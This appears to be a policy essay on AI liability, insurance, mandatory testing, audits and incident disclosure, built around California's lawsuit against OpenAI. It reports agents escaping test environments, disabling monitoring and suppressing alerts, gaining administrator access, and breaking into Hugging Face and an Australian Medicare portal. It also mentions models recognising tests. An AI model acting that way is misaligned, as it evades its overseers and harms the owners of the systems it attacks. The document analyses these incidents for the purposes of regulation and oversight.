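Strict liability can work worse than negligence when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $5 trillion in harm. A $600 million precaution would halve that chance, saving society $2.5 billion on average. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has shown reasonable care and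 owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. It would therefore spend the $600 million to avoid $1 billion in expected damages. This works only if the court knows that reasonable care included that precaution, which is doubtful in a field that changes every few months.

Weil would also use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. After a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk it had taken. If the catastrophe happened, $4 trillion of the harm would go unpaid, and at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, that is an expected $4 billion. Suppose the same project also has a 1% chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm. To charge the developer for the expected $4 billion, a court would have to award $400 billion after the near miss. The developer could pay that. Its expected losses would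 then total about $5 billion, so it would spend $2 billion to remove both risks.

An award of $400 billion would be 4,000 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law. The award would also depend on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall to $40 billion, and at 1% it would be $4 trillion and bankrupt the company. If the developer had only a 20% chance of being held liable for either event, the award would have to be about $900 billion to make the precaution worth its cost. Awards of that size would also give the developer an enormous incentive to hide near misses.

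Weil's third proposal is compulsory insurance. An insurer can pay victims more than the developer owns, and can charge a careless developer a higher premium. The developer then pays for the risk every year, whether or not an accident happens.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate. Many of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which would gain from this market. Even if such policies become available, a $5 billion policy would cover only 0.1% of the harm from a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a trillion-dollar developer could already pay far more than $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help more with a company worth $1 billion whose model could do $5 billion of harm.

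Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it charges both the same premium, the careless company has even less reason to change. Insurers don't seem ready to do this. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary insurance policies whose premiums don't account for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

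Similar ambiguity about what policies covered proved costly in cyber insurance. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, which makes their policies clearer but leaves victims with less money to claim. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues propose basing premiums partly on tests of a system, much as companies test their networks by hiring people to attack them. But three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

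For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined insurance with a limit on liability for nuclear accidents. Kierans and colleagues note that the limit does nothing to reduce the danger, but think something similar could reward AI developers for adopting strict safety standards. The reward would have to depend on following the standards. If the law capped the trillion-dollar developer's liability at $50 billion unconditionally, its expected loss would fall to $50 million, and it would have even less reason to spend $2 billion on safety.

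### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face was reluctant to go to court, but on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI sold a defective product, which would be difficult with an unreleased model.

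The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, while it removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, put them in a test environment they could escape from, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

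The complaint says OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint describes some other incidents as attacks, including one on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent allegedly hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The state also says OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

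IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. Six days after filing the suit, Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office sent the company an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told Myrow that it had not stonewalled, had briefed the office several times, and had found no other incident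 as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have briefed the office several times without handing over the records.

OpenAI also said that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

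Similar problems at other developers, such as Anthropic's three breaches, are a weak defence to the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true. OpenAI has said that its automated monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack. That will help the state if OpenAI's assurances were as broad as the complaint alleges. OpenAI may have a stronger defence to the nuisance claim. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and OpenAI can reply that it has to test dangerous abilities somewhere.

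California wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI pay civil penalties, return any money or property it obtained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named companies would owe at most $400,000, a tenth of the lowest outside estimate of the computing cost of OpenAI's own investigation. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion.

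A court order could matter more than damages. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor agents constantly, it would have to do so even if it bore only a small share of the harm from an escape. The order would not depend on how much OpenAI could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would not arise. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to write rules for a technology that specialists are still learning to control.

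Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand records from the other. The public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

States have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It names Altman personally and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also seeks damages for the state's residents, which California's suit does not. OpenAI has fought to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In October, a bipartisan group of eight states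 sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases are mostly about ChatGPT users, so OpenAI also risks losing customers.

### Investigations as evidence

When a developer investigates an accident, it also creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue. California's lawsuit relies heavily on what OpenAI disclosed. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the company, and the Associated Press reports that Bonta also cited two of its publications. In one, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). A lawyer might therefore advise another developer to put fewer warnings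 in writing.

Concern about liability often leads companies to limit what they record and share about computer break-ins. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers often direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a report at all. This can protect a company in court, but its own security staff may never get a full account of what went wrong, and its insurer and other companies learn even less.

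Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing before an accident. Suppose a developer expects to pay for 2% of the harm from a flaw it didn't know about, but 30% if its records show that it knew and did nothing. In the example with $500 million of harm, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay $10 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, it will spend $20 million on the repair to avoid paying $150 million in damages. It is therefore better off not testing, even if the test is free. Courts could remove this advantage by treating the failure to test as carelessness too.

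British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raises a similar problem. Khaleej Times reports that the province accuses OpenAI of failing to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A developer that never looks for such activity has none to report, so if courts punish only developers that found it and stayed silent, some may look less.

Under American law, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs a company made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI's new safeguards should not count against it in a negligence case. Courts often don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. Extending it would make it harder for victims to prove what happened. A compromise would be to keep an investigator's opinions about blame out of court while letting plaintiffs see the underlying records.

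Insurers could also push companies to document incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A company that wanted its insurer to pay would then have a strong reason to produce one. The insurer could use the findings to set premiums and advise other customers, even if the public never saw them.

Kierans and colleagues argue that openness can protect a developer in court. They point out that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk management framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force in the United States because courts can use them to decide what reasonable care means. A developer that can show it followed such a standard, and explain how it weighed the risks, has a better defence than one that asks the court to trust it. Kierans and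 colleagues cite research on nuclear security, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough risk management records can significantly reduce a company's liability.

Liability gives careful developers a reason to keep good records of their safety testing. Suppose a developer faces a $500 million claim, and good records would reduce its chance of losing from 40% to 10%. The records would save it $150 million on average. If a careless developer faced the same claim and its records would raise its chance of losing from 40% to 80%, they would cost it $200 million on average. It will prefer to keep no records unless courts hold their absence against it. A judge who did so would be reasoning like the suspicious customers in the disclosure example.

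Published standards also protect a developer only as far as courts think the standards are good enough. If frontier developers all agreed on and followed weak standards, a court could still find them negligent, as one did in the tugboat case.

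## Mandatory testing and independent audits

A lawsuit over a dangerous model usually comes after the model has hurt someone, and the court must then decide what a careful developer would have done. A legislature can decide that in advance. It can order developers to test their models, let outsiders test them, open their safety practices to an auditor, or wait for permission before a release. These four duties, which people often call "mandatory testing", affect developers' decisions differently, and developers can game each one in a different way.

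### Four duties

Mandatory testing forces a developer to learn something it might have preferred not to know. That is enough to protect the public if the developer would repair any flaw it found, but a developer that bears very little of the harm will sell the model anyway. If the developer designs the test, it can easily weaken it, for example by giving its testers two days instead of two weeks. If the law specifies the test, the developer can train the model to pass it.

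When developers must let outsiders test their models, they no longer control how the tests are designed. Outside testers are more likely to find a flaw because they have no launch date to meet, but they can test only what they receive. A developer could hand over the model four days before launch, supply only the version with every filter switched on, or argue that an early version is too experimental to fall under the requirement. The developer also doesn't have to fix a flaw that outsiders find, although ignoring it may make the developer's conduct harder to defend in court.

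A safety audit examines the company instead of the model. The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its safety framework, whether its monitors were running and who responded to their warnings. An auditor who asked for a list of unmonitored work before the Hugging Face attack might have found the evaluations that led to it. The easiest way to pass an audit is to promise very little. If a framework says that the company monitors agents "where appropriate", an auditor will struggle to find a breach. A company that picks and pays its own auditor may also get a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat did.

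Requiring approval before release gives a developer a reason to repair a flawed model even if it would bear none of the harm. Suppose the flawed model would earn its developer $100 million, and a regulator refuses to approve it until the developer has spent $20 million on a repair. The developer will pay for the repair because otherwise it loses the $100 million. But a regulator that refuses by mistake keeps a useful product from everyone. Developers can also get around the requirement by presenting a new model as a small update to an approved one, or by using a model inside the company for months before they apply. A rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

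Approval also works badly on its own, since a regulator without test results has little to base a decision on.

### A limited release before a full one

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out mathematically which rules would lead a profit-seeking developer to do what is best for society. In their model, a single developer has finished an AI product and can sell it in the short run and the long run. Because it has no competitors, it sets its price equal to the benefit each buyer gets. Each buyer's use also does some harm to every household, including those that never bought the product, but at the start nobody knows how much.

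The developer can sell to everyone at once or start with a limited group, which the paper calls beta testing. Selling to a larger group makes society more likely to learn something about the harm but also causes more of it. In the second period, the developer can expand its sales or withdraw the product.

Let u be the benefit to a user, after subtracting any harm that users expect to suffer themselves. Let h be the harm that one more user does, on average, to each household, and let N be the number of households. If the developer suffers as much as one household does, society should want a full release straight away only if

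u ≥ (N + 1)h,

but the developer will prefer one if

u ≥ h.

Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user in a country of a million households. If each user does 0.05 cents of harm to every household, the total harm per user is $500, so the product does more harm than good. The developer considers only the 0.05 cents of harm each user does to it. It would hold back only if that figure exceeded $100, whereas society should want a limited trial once it passes about 0.01 cents. A developer unaffected by the harm would release anything people were willing to buy.

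The paper also assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. They sincerely believe that the harm will be small, and the regulator can't observe this belief. This matters a lot for liability, because a developer responds to the damages it expects to pay.

Suppose a product would earn its developer 100 and its users would also gain 100. After a limited trial, the regulator thinks the product has a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of harm to outsiders and a 90% chance of doing none. The expected harm is 200, so the developer should withdraw the product. The table shows whether the developer would withdraw it.

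| Rule | Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | What it expects to pay | Does it sell the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required trial only | 10% | 0 | Yes |
| Trial and full liability | 10% | 200 | No |
| Trial and full liability | 1% | 20 | Yes |
| Trial and liability capped at revenue | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| Trial and approval | Any | 0 | No, because the regulator refuses |

A required trial produces information, but a developer that bears none of the harm has no reason to act on the results. Full liability gives it a reason, provided that it agrees with the regulator about the risk. A developer that is too optimistic expects to pay 20, so it sells the product. If the law caps liability at what the developer earns, it sells the product even if it agrees with the regulator, because it has a 90% chance of keeping the 100 it earns and can't lose more than that.

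Deciding on approval without a trial keeps good products off the market. If a regulator estimates that an untested product has a 10% chance of causing harm, it has to refuse approval, although nine in ten such products would be harmless. If a small trial could reveal the harmful ones, society would gain 90 on average instead of nothing.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider taxing the developer in advance, based on the expected harm. At the release stage, a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful product works as well as a ban. At the trial stage, the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, but a developer that had to report its beliefs would claim to be pessimistic in order to pay less.

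In one analysis, the best policy combines a required trial with approval. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise, it limits sales to a small group and uses the results to decide whether the developer may expand sales or must withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works if liability is capped.

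The "mandatory" trial in this model is a limit on early sales. The developer also wants to learn about the product, but it would choose a larger trial than society would because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders. The paper leaves out the fixed costs of testing and doesn't model red-teaming, so its results reveal little about a developer that refuses to spend $2 million on a laboratory test that exposes no one.

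Some developers limit early sales voluntarily. The paper's example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer holds back a product with willing buyers only if it expects to suffer from the harm itself. Real developers may also worry about their reputation or care about other people, so one restricted release doesn't prove that a rule is unnecessary.

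The gap between the developer's choice and society's is wider if users misjudge the harm to themselves. Economists call this an "internality". Suppose a student relies on a chatbot for every essay and never learns to write. If she doesn't foresee this, she still pays full price for it, so the developer loses nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a required trial with approval still works best in this case, but the regulator has to look for harm to users as well as to non-users.

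### Who decides what to build

Earlier versions of the paper were less favourable to regulatory approval because in them the developer chooses how novel its product is. In the version that Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) revised in January 2024, a more novel product is more useful, but its possible harm is harder to predict. A regulator that controls trials and releases can block the worst products, but the developer still doesn't pay for the harm from approved products, so it builds something more novel than society would want.

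That version recommended combining required trials with liability. This worked even when liability was capped, because the trial revealed the exact harm, and a developer that knows it will owe everything it earns has no reason to sell. In the latest version, the trial leaves some uncertainty about the harm, so a developer with capped liability can gamble on a good outcome, as in the table. This is probably more realistic for frontier models, since current safety tests rarely establish how much harm a model will do.

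In a September 2024 revision of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues considered a regulator that threatens to reject any product more novel than the ideal. The threat isn't credible because, once the developer has spent the money and built the product, a regulator that cares about the public will want to approve it if it does more good than harm. They therefore called trials with approval a second-best policy, but by March 2025 they reported that this policy achieved the best possible outcome (Guerreiro et al., 2025).

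In the latest version, the developer no longer chooses how novel its product is, so "the best possible outcome" means the best use of a product that already exists. But frontier developers also decide what to train next. Requiring approval doesn't give them enough reason to consider the harm from models that might pass, which is a good argument for keeping liability as well.

Society can want more novelty than the developer does, however, if a trial is possible. In a numerical example from the September 2024 revision, the developer chooses a novelty level of 0.6 and sells to everyone at once. A planner who also had to sell to everyone at once would choose 0.16, but one who could run a trial first would choose 10.7. Being able to withdraw a bad product makes more novel ones worth trying. This argument fails for a model with open weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

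### When a weak rule lowers safety

Many AI products are built by two companies, one that trains a general-purpose model and another that adapts it, for example for use in clinics. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for the second company can make the finished product less safe.

In their model, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. A second company then adds its own improvements, and the two split the revenue. A simplified example with safety alone shows the problem. Suppose each point of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally, and adding x points costs a company x²/10. Each company keeps adding points until the next one would cost more than the 1 it earns, which happens at five points. The finished product therefore has a safety level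 of 10.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 for the finished product | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 12 for the finished product | 1.05 | 10.95 | 12 | 11.9 | 0 |
| 7 for the developer's model | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 7 for the developer's model and 14 for the finished product | 7 | 7 | 14 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

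If the minimum for the finished product is 8, the developer knows that the second company must reach it. If the developer adds nothing, it still collects its half of the revenue and has no costs, so it earns 8 instead of 7.5. The second company does all the work and stops at 8, because another point would cost more than it earned. In this example, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 lowers safety, and one below 7.5 changes nothing.

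A minimum above 10 can't lower safety in this way, because it requires more than the companies would have provided without the law. The developer will still leave as much of the work as it can to the second company, so with a minimum of 12 it does just enough to keep that company from dropping the product. If a standard is so strict that the product can't make money, one or both companies will drop the product.

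A standard for the developer's model avoids the problem because the developer can't pass the required safety work on to the other company. Standards for both companies can even raise both companies' profits. Without a rule, each does too little safety work because it ignores the revenue that work brings the other. A law can correct this by making both do more, much as an enforced agreement would stop two developers from rushing.

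Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can reduce safety in a broad class of cases. In these cases, costs rise with the square of the investment, and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. For one simulated case, they solved their game-theoretic model under 105,651 combinations of standards and found that some lowered safety, while others left both companies better off.

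The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If a test concerns harm to strangers and customers don't care how a product scores, companies may provide no safety without a law, in which case even a weak standard is an improvement. The danger of backfiring is therefore greatest for faults that customers notice. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety as a single number and reliably punish companies that fall short, which nobody can yet do for frontier models.

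To simplify, Guerreiro and colleagues model one company and an unknown harm, while Laufer and colleagues model two companies and a known level of safety. Both papers give legislators a reason to put duties on the developer itself instead of relying on the businesses and customers that use its models.

### Laws and bills

Existing and proposed laws combine the four duties differently.

| Law or bill | Who does the checking | What a bad result can lead to | Effect on other laws | Date |
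|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The developer, and the European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission can demand repairs, restrict sales or order a recall | Applies directly in every member state | Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US Congress | Independent auditors, for the largest developers | Approval before release is not among the duties its sponsors list | Uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
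| SB 813, California, as introduced | Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general | The developer gets no certificate and so no extra protection in court | Changes how California courts treat certified developers | Introduced in 2025 |
| AB 1405, California, as introduced | Auditors that register with the state | Its rules apply to auditors, not developers | Supports audits that other state laws require | Introduced in 2025 |

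The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate it. The developer has no say over which experts the Commission appoints for the evaluation, so it can't choose lenient ones. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

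Guerreiro and colleagues consider Europe's approach close to the policy they recommend, because it bans some uses of AI and provides "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision. They contrast it with the United States, which has relied more on liability after harm occurs. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, because companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and a developer can release a general-purpose model in Europe without the Commission's approval.

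The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act would create the first federal audit duty of this kind in the United States. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it with support from Democrats including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Depending on their size, developers would have to publish model cards, manage their risks under a written framework, report incidents and undergo independent audits.

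The bill covers companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development. Franklin said this would limit it to a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups. A spending threshold is harder to avoid than one based on a single model, since a developer can't escape it by splitting its work into several smaller models. But it could miss a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or starts from someone else's open weights. Such a company may also have too little money to pay damages, so liability wouldn't deter it much either.

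SB 813, as introduced, would let developers seek certification from private bodies, and a certificate would help them defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. Developers that expected lawsuits would have a reason to volunteer for testing. But if they could choose among several bodies, the most lenient might attract the most business. People harmed by a certified model could also find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifying body had missed an obvious fault.

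AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report misconduct. Registration could make a legal duty to hire an auditor more effective, though it wouldn't create that duty. Without some standard for who qualifies, a developer could comply with such a duty by hiring a consultant who has never examined a frontier model.

### One national rule or many state rules

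Federal law in the United States can override, or pre-empt, state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, or set a uniform standard and forbid states to go further. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform standards for audits, transparency, incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risks.

A single standard would avoid duplicated work. If ten states each required their own audit of the same monitoring system, the tenth would probably find little that the first nine had missed, and the few qualified auditors would have less time for other work. Most states also lack the staff to judge a frontier developer's safety case.

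However, developers usually sell the same model throughout the country. If one state requires a thorough audit, people in the other states also benefit from any fixes that follow. A federal standard stricter than most state laws could still leave everyone less safe if it replaced the strictest one. Congress could also take years to update it. California and New York passed laws on disclosure by frontier developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while Congress was still debating what a national law should contain.

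A federal law's effect on lawsuits may matter as much as its effect on audits. California's case against OpenAI rests on state nuisance and unfair competition laws. Such cases would be unaffected if a federal law overrode only state audit rules, but a law that overrode all state rules on the safety of frontier models might give developers a new defence. Developers would then be required to undergo audits instead of facing liability, and Guerreiro and colleagues' model suggests that an audit without approval or liability does little to stop a developer that bears none of the harm.

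### Why developers support some audits

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

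In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic was more favourable after the legislature made some of the changes the company had asked for. The governor vetoed the bill.

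The company's support for a federal audit two years later is consistent with that argument, but it may also reflect a wish to escape state laws or a change of mind. The company announced its support two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and just after Altman had promised to admit embedded evaluators. By then, a legal duty to accept an audit would have added less to what the company had already promised.

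Developers can also gain from a rule that binds their rivals. In the earlier race, each developer earned 3 more if both tested than if both rushed, so each should be willing to pay up to 3 in audit costs for a law that made both test. A developer that would have tested anyway gains even more if its rivals had planned to rush. The public gains too, so a developer's self-interest in supporting such a law is no reason to reject it.

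A large developer might also support expensive audits because smaller competitors can't afford them. This is a weaker explanation for supporting the FRONTIER Act, which is meant to apply only to the largest companies. It would be a stronger explanation if Congress later extended the same duties to all developers.

Companies' influence over the audit standard seems a more serious concern. An "independent audit" could mean something as broad as METR's arrangement at Anthropic or as narrow as the terms OpenAI agreed with its evaluators in November. If the law adopted OpenAI's terms, the company would have to change almost nothing. A company that supports a bill early is more likely to be consulted when legislators write the definitions. CBS News reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, so its endorsement doesn't commit it to the rest.

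The economists Callander and Li, whose work Guerreiro and colleagues summarise, offer another reason why established companies may work well with a regulator. The companies and the regulator both benefit from the products already on the market and want only innovations that improve on them. A new company loses nothing by replacing those products, so it will push for approval whenever that is profitable. More competition therefore makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from companies. But a regulator that relied on established companies for this reason could end up protecting them.

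### Cost and delay

The most common objection to required testing is that it costs money and delays useful products. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the direct cost of a test is small. Delay is the larger problem, because a hospital that waits a month for a better diagnostic tool may lose patients the tool would have saved.

Guerreiro and colleagues argued in the January 2024 version of their paper that requiring a trial for every product would be nearly optimal, because the trial would take up only a small part of the product's life. That reasoning applies less well to frontier models. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. If the older model had spent 30 days in a required trial, it would have lost about two-fifths of its time as OpenAI's newest model.

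The delay can be much shorter if testing starts before the model is ready to launch. For example, SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days and ended before the launch. Audits of a company's practices needn't delay a launch, since an auditor can do the work throughout the year. A regulator could also exempt models that add little new uncertainty, as the latest version of the paper recommends. The regulator would have to decide for itself which models qualify, because a developer has an incentive to call its next model a routine update.

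### Tests that miss dangers

Critics can also reply that nobody knows how to test these models well enough to base a legal decision on the result. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches six of them without failing any safe ones. Four of the 94 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. That reduction is well worth having, but calling the models that passed "safe" would be misleading.

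The real figures are unknown, and models that can recognise a test may make it look more reliable than it is. This is a stronger argument against giving developers legal protection for passing than against testing itself. Such protection would give developers less reason to look for the four dangerous models the test missed. A regulator can respond to the remaining doubt by allowing a limited release first.

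Poor tests also strengthen the case for audits, because an auditor doesn't need to know how to measure a model's alignment to check whether a company's monitors were running. A legislature could therefore require audits now and approval later for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, once testers can measure them more reliably. Until then, it would do better to require competent testing than to write a specific test into law, because developers would soon learn to pass that test.

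### Slow regulators

To test frontier models, a regulator needs staff who understand them and enough computing power to run the tests. Without its own experts, it would have to rely on what developers told it. The September 2024 revision of Guerreiro and colleagues' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* cites a count of large AI models in which industry had developed 71, industry and universities together six, universities alone two, and governments two. The paper concludes that governments would need to invest heavily before they could run a system of testing and approval.

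They compare the policy to the approval of medicines, which companies must test before selling. The comparison supports the idea that a government can delay a profitable product until it has seen evidence. But a drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, whereas developers often change their models and safeguards. OpenAI supplied an updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's tests. Developers might put off repairs if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, the original approval would soon be weak evidence about the model people were using.

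Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. People will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the benefits lost when an official delays a good one. A deadline would help, for example by letting a developer go ahead if the regulator hasn't answered within 30 days. But an understaffed regulator would then approve models by default, and a developer could improve its chances by submitting evidence late. The 30 days should therefore start only when the application is complete.

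### Foreign rivals

A strict law in one country could also help developers elsewhere. If American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese companies don't, customers abroad may buy from Chinese companies instead, and the world would be no safer. This objection is stronger against required approval than against audits, which don't have to delay a release.

The concern that mandatory testing would put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign rivals is weaker if the rule applies to everyone who sells in the United States, wherever they are based. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would then face the same delay as its American rivals. American developers could still lose sales in countries without such a rule.

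Guerreiro and colleagues point out that national rules can be enough when an AI product does harm only in the country that uses it, as a fake nude picture may. Countries generally have to cooperate when the harm can cross borders, as it can with a stolen model or an engineered virus. Otherwise each country has too little reason to be strict, because much of the benefit of its rules goes to foreigners.

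Sales rules also can't constrain a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights for free, since it needs no customers in the country. A government can still test such a model after release, as METR did with DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, and warn hospitals and banks about what it finds.

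## Mandatory disclosure, incident reporting and protection for those who speak up

A government that tests a model can warn the hospitals and banks at risk from it. But a developer that runs the test itself, or finds that its agent has broken into someone else's computers, may not tell those affected unless the law requires it.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security staff had documented the break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The case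 is a useful test of disclosure rules because OpenAI took so long to report a break-in that did little harm.

### What a disclosure rule must settle

Legislators have to decide what developers must report. The OpenAI agent that hacked Australia's Medicare web portal read some program files and settings and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A rule that covers only serious harm would miss this incident, though the next agent to use the same method might do more harm. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers also report near misses, dangerous abilities and the results of safety tests. Under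 a rule that broad, however, an agency could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one.

What can be done with a report depends on who receives it. The website's owner can repair the site, a regulator can compare incidents across companies, and other developers can check whether their own agents do the same. Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute their own. This gives developers a reason to join, but a careless developer that stays out never receives the warnings, which harms the people its models put at risk.

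The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in, and the other 29 passed before it told Services Australia. The company said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

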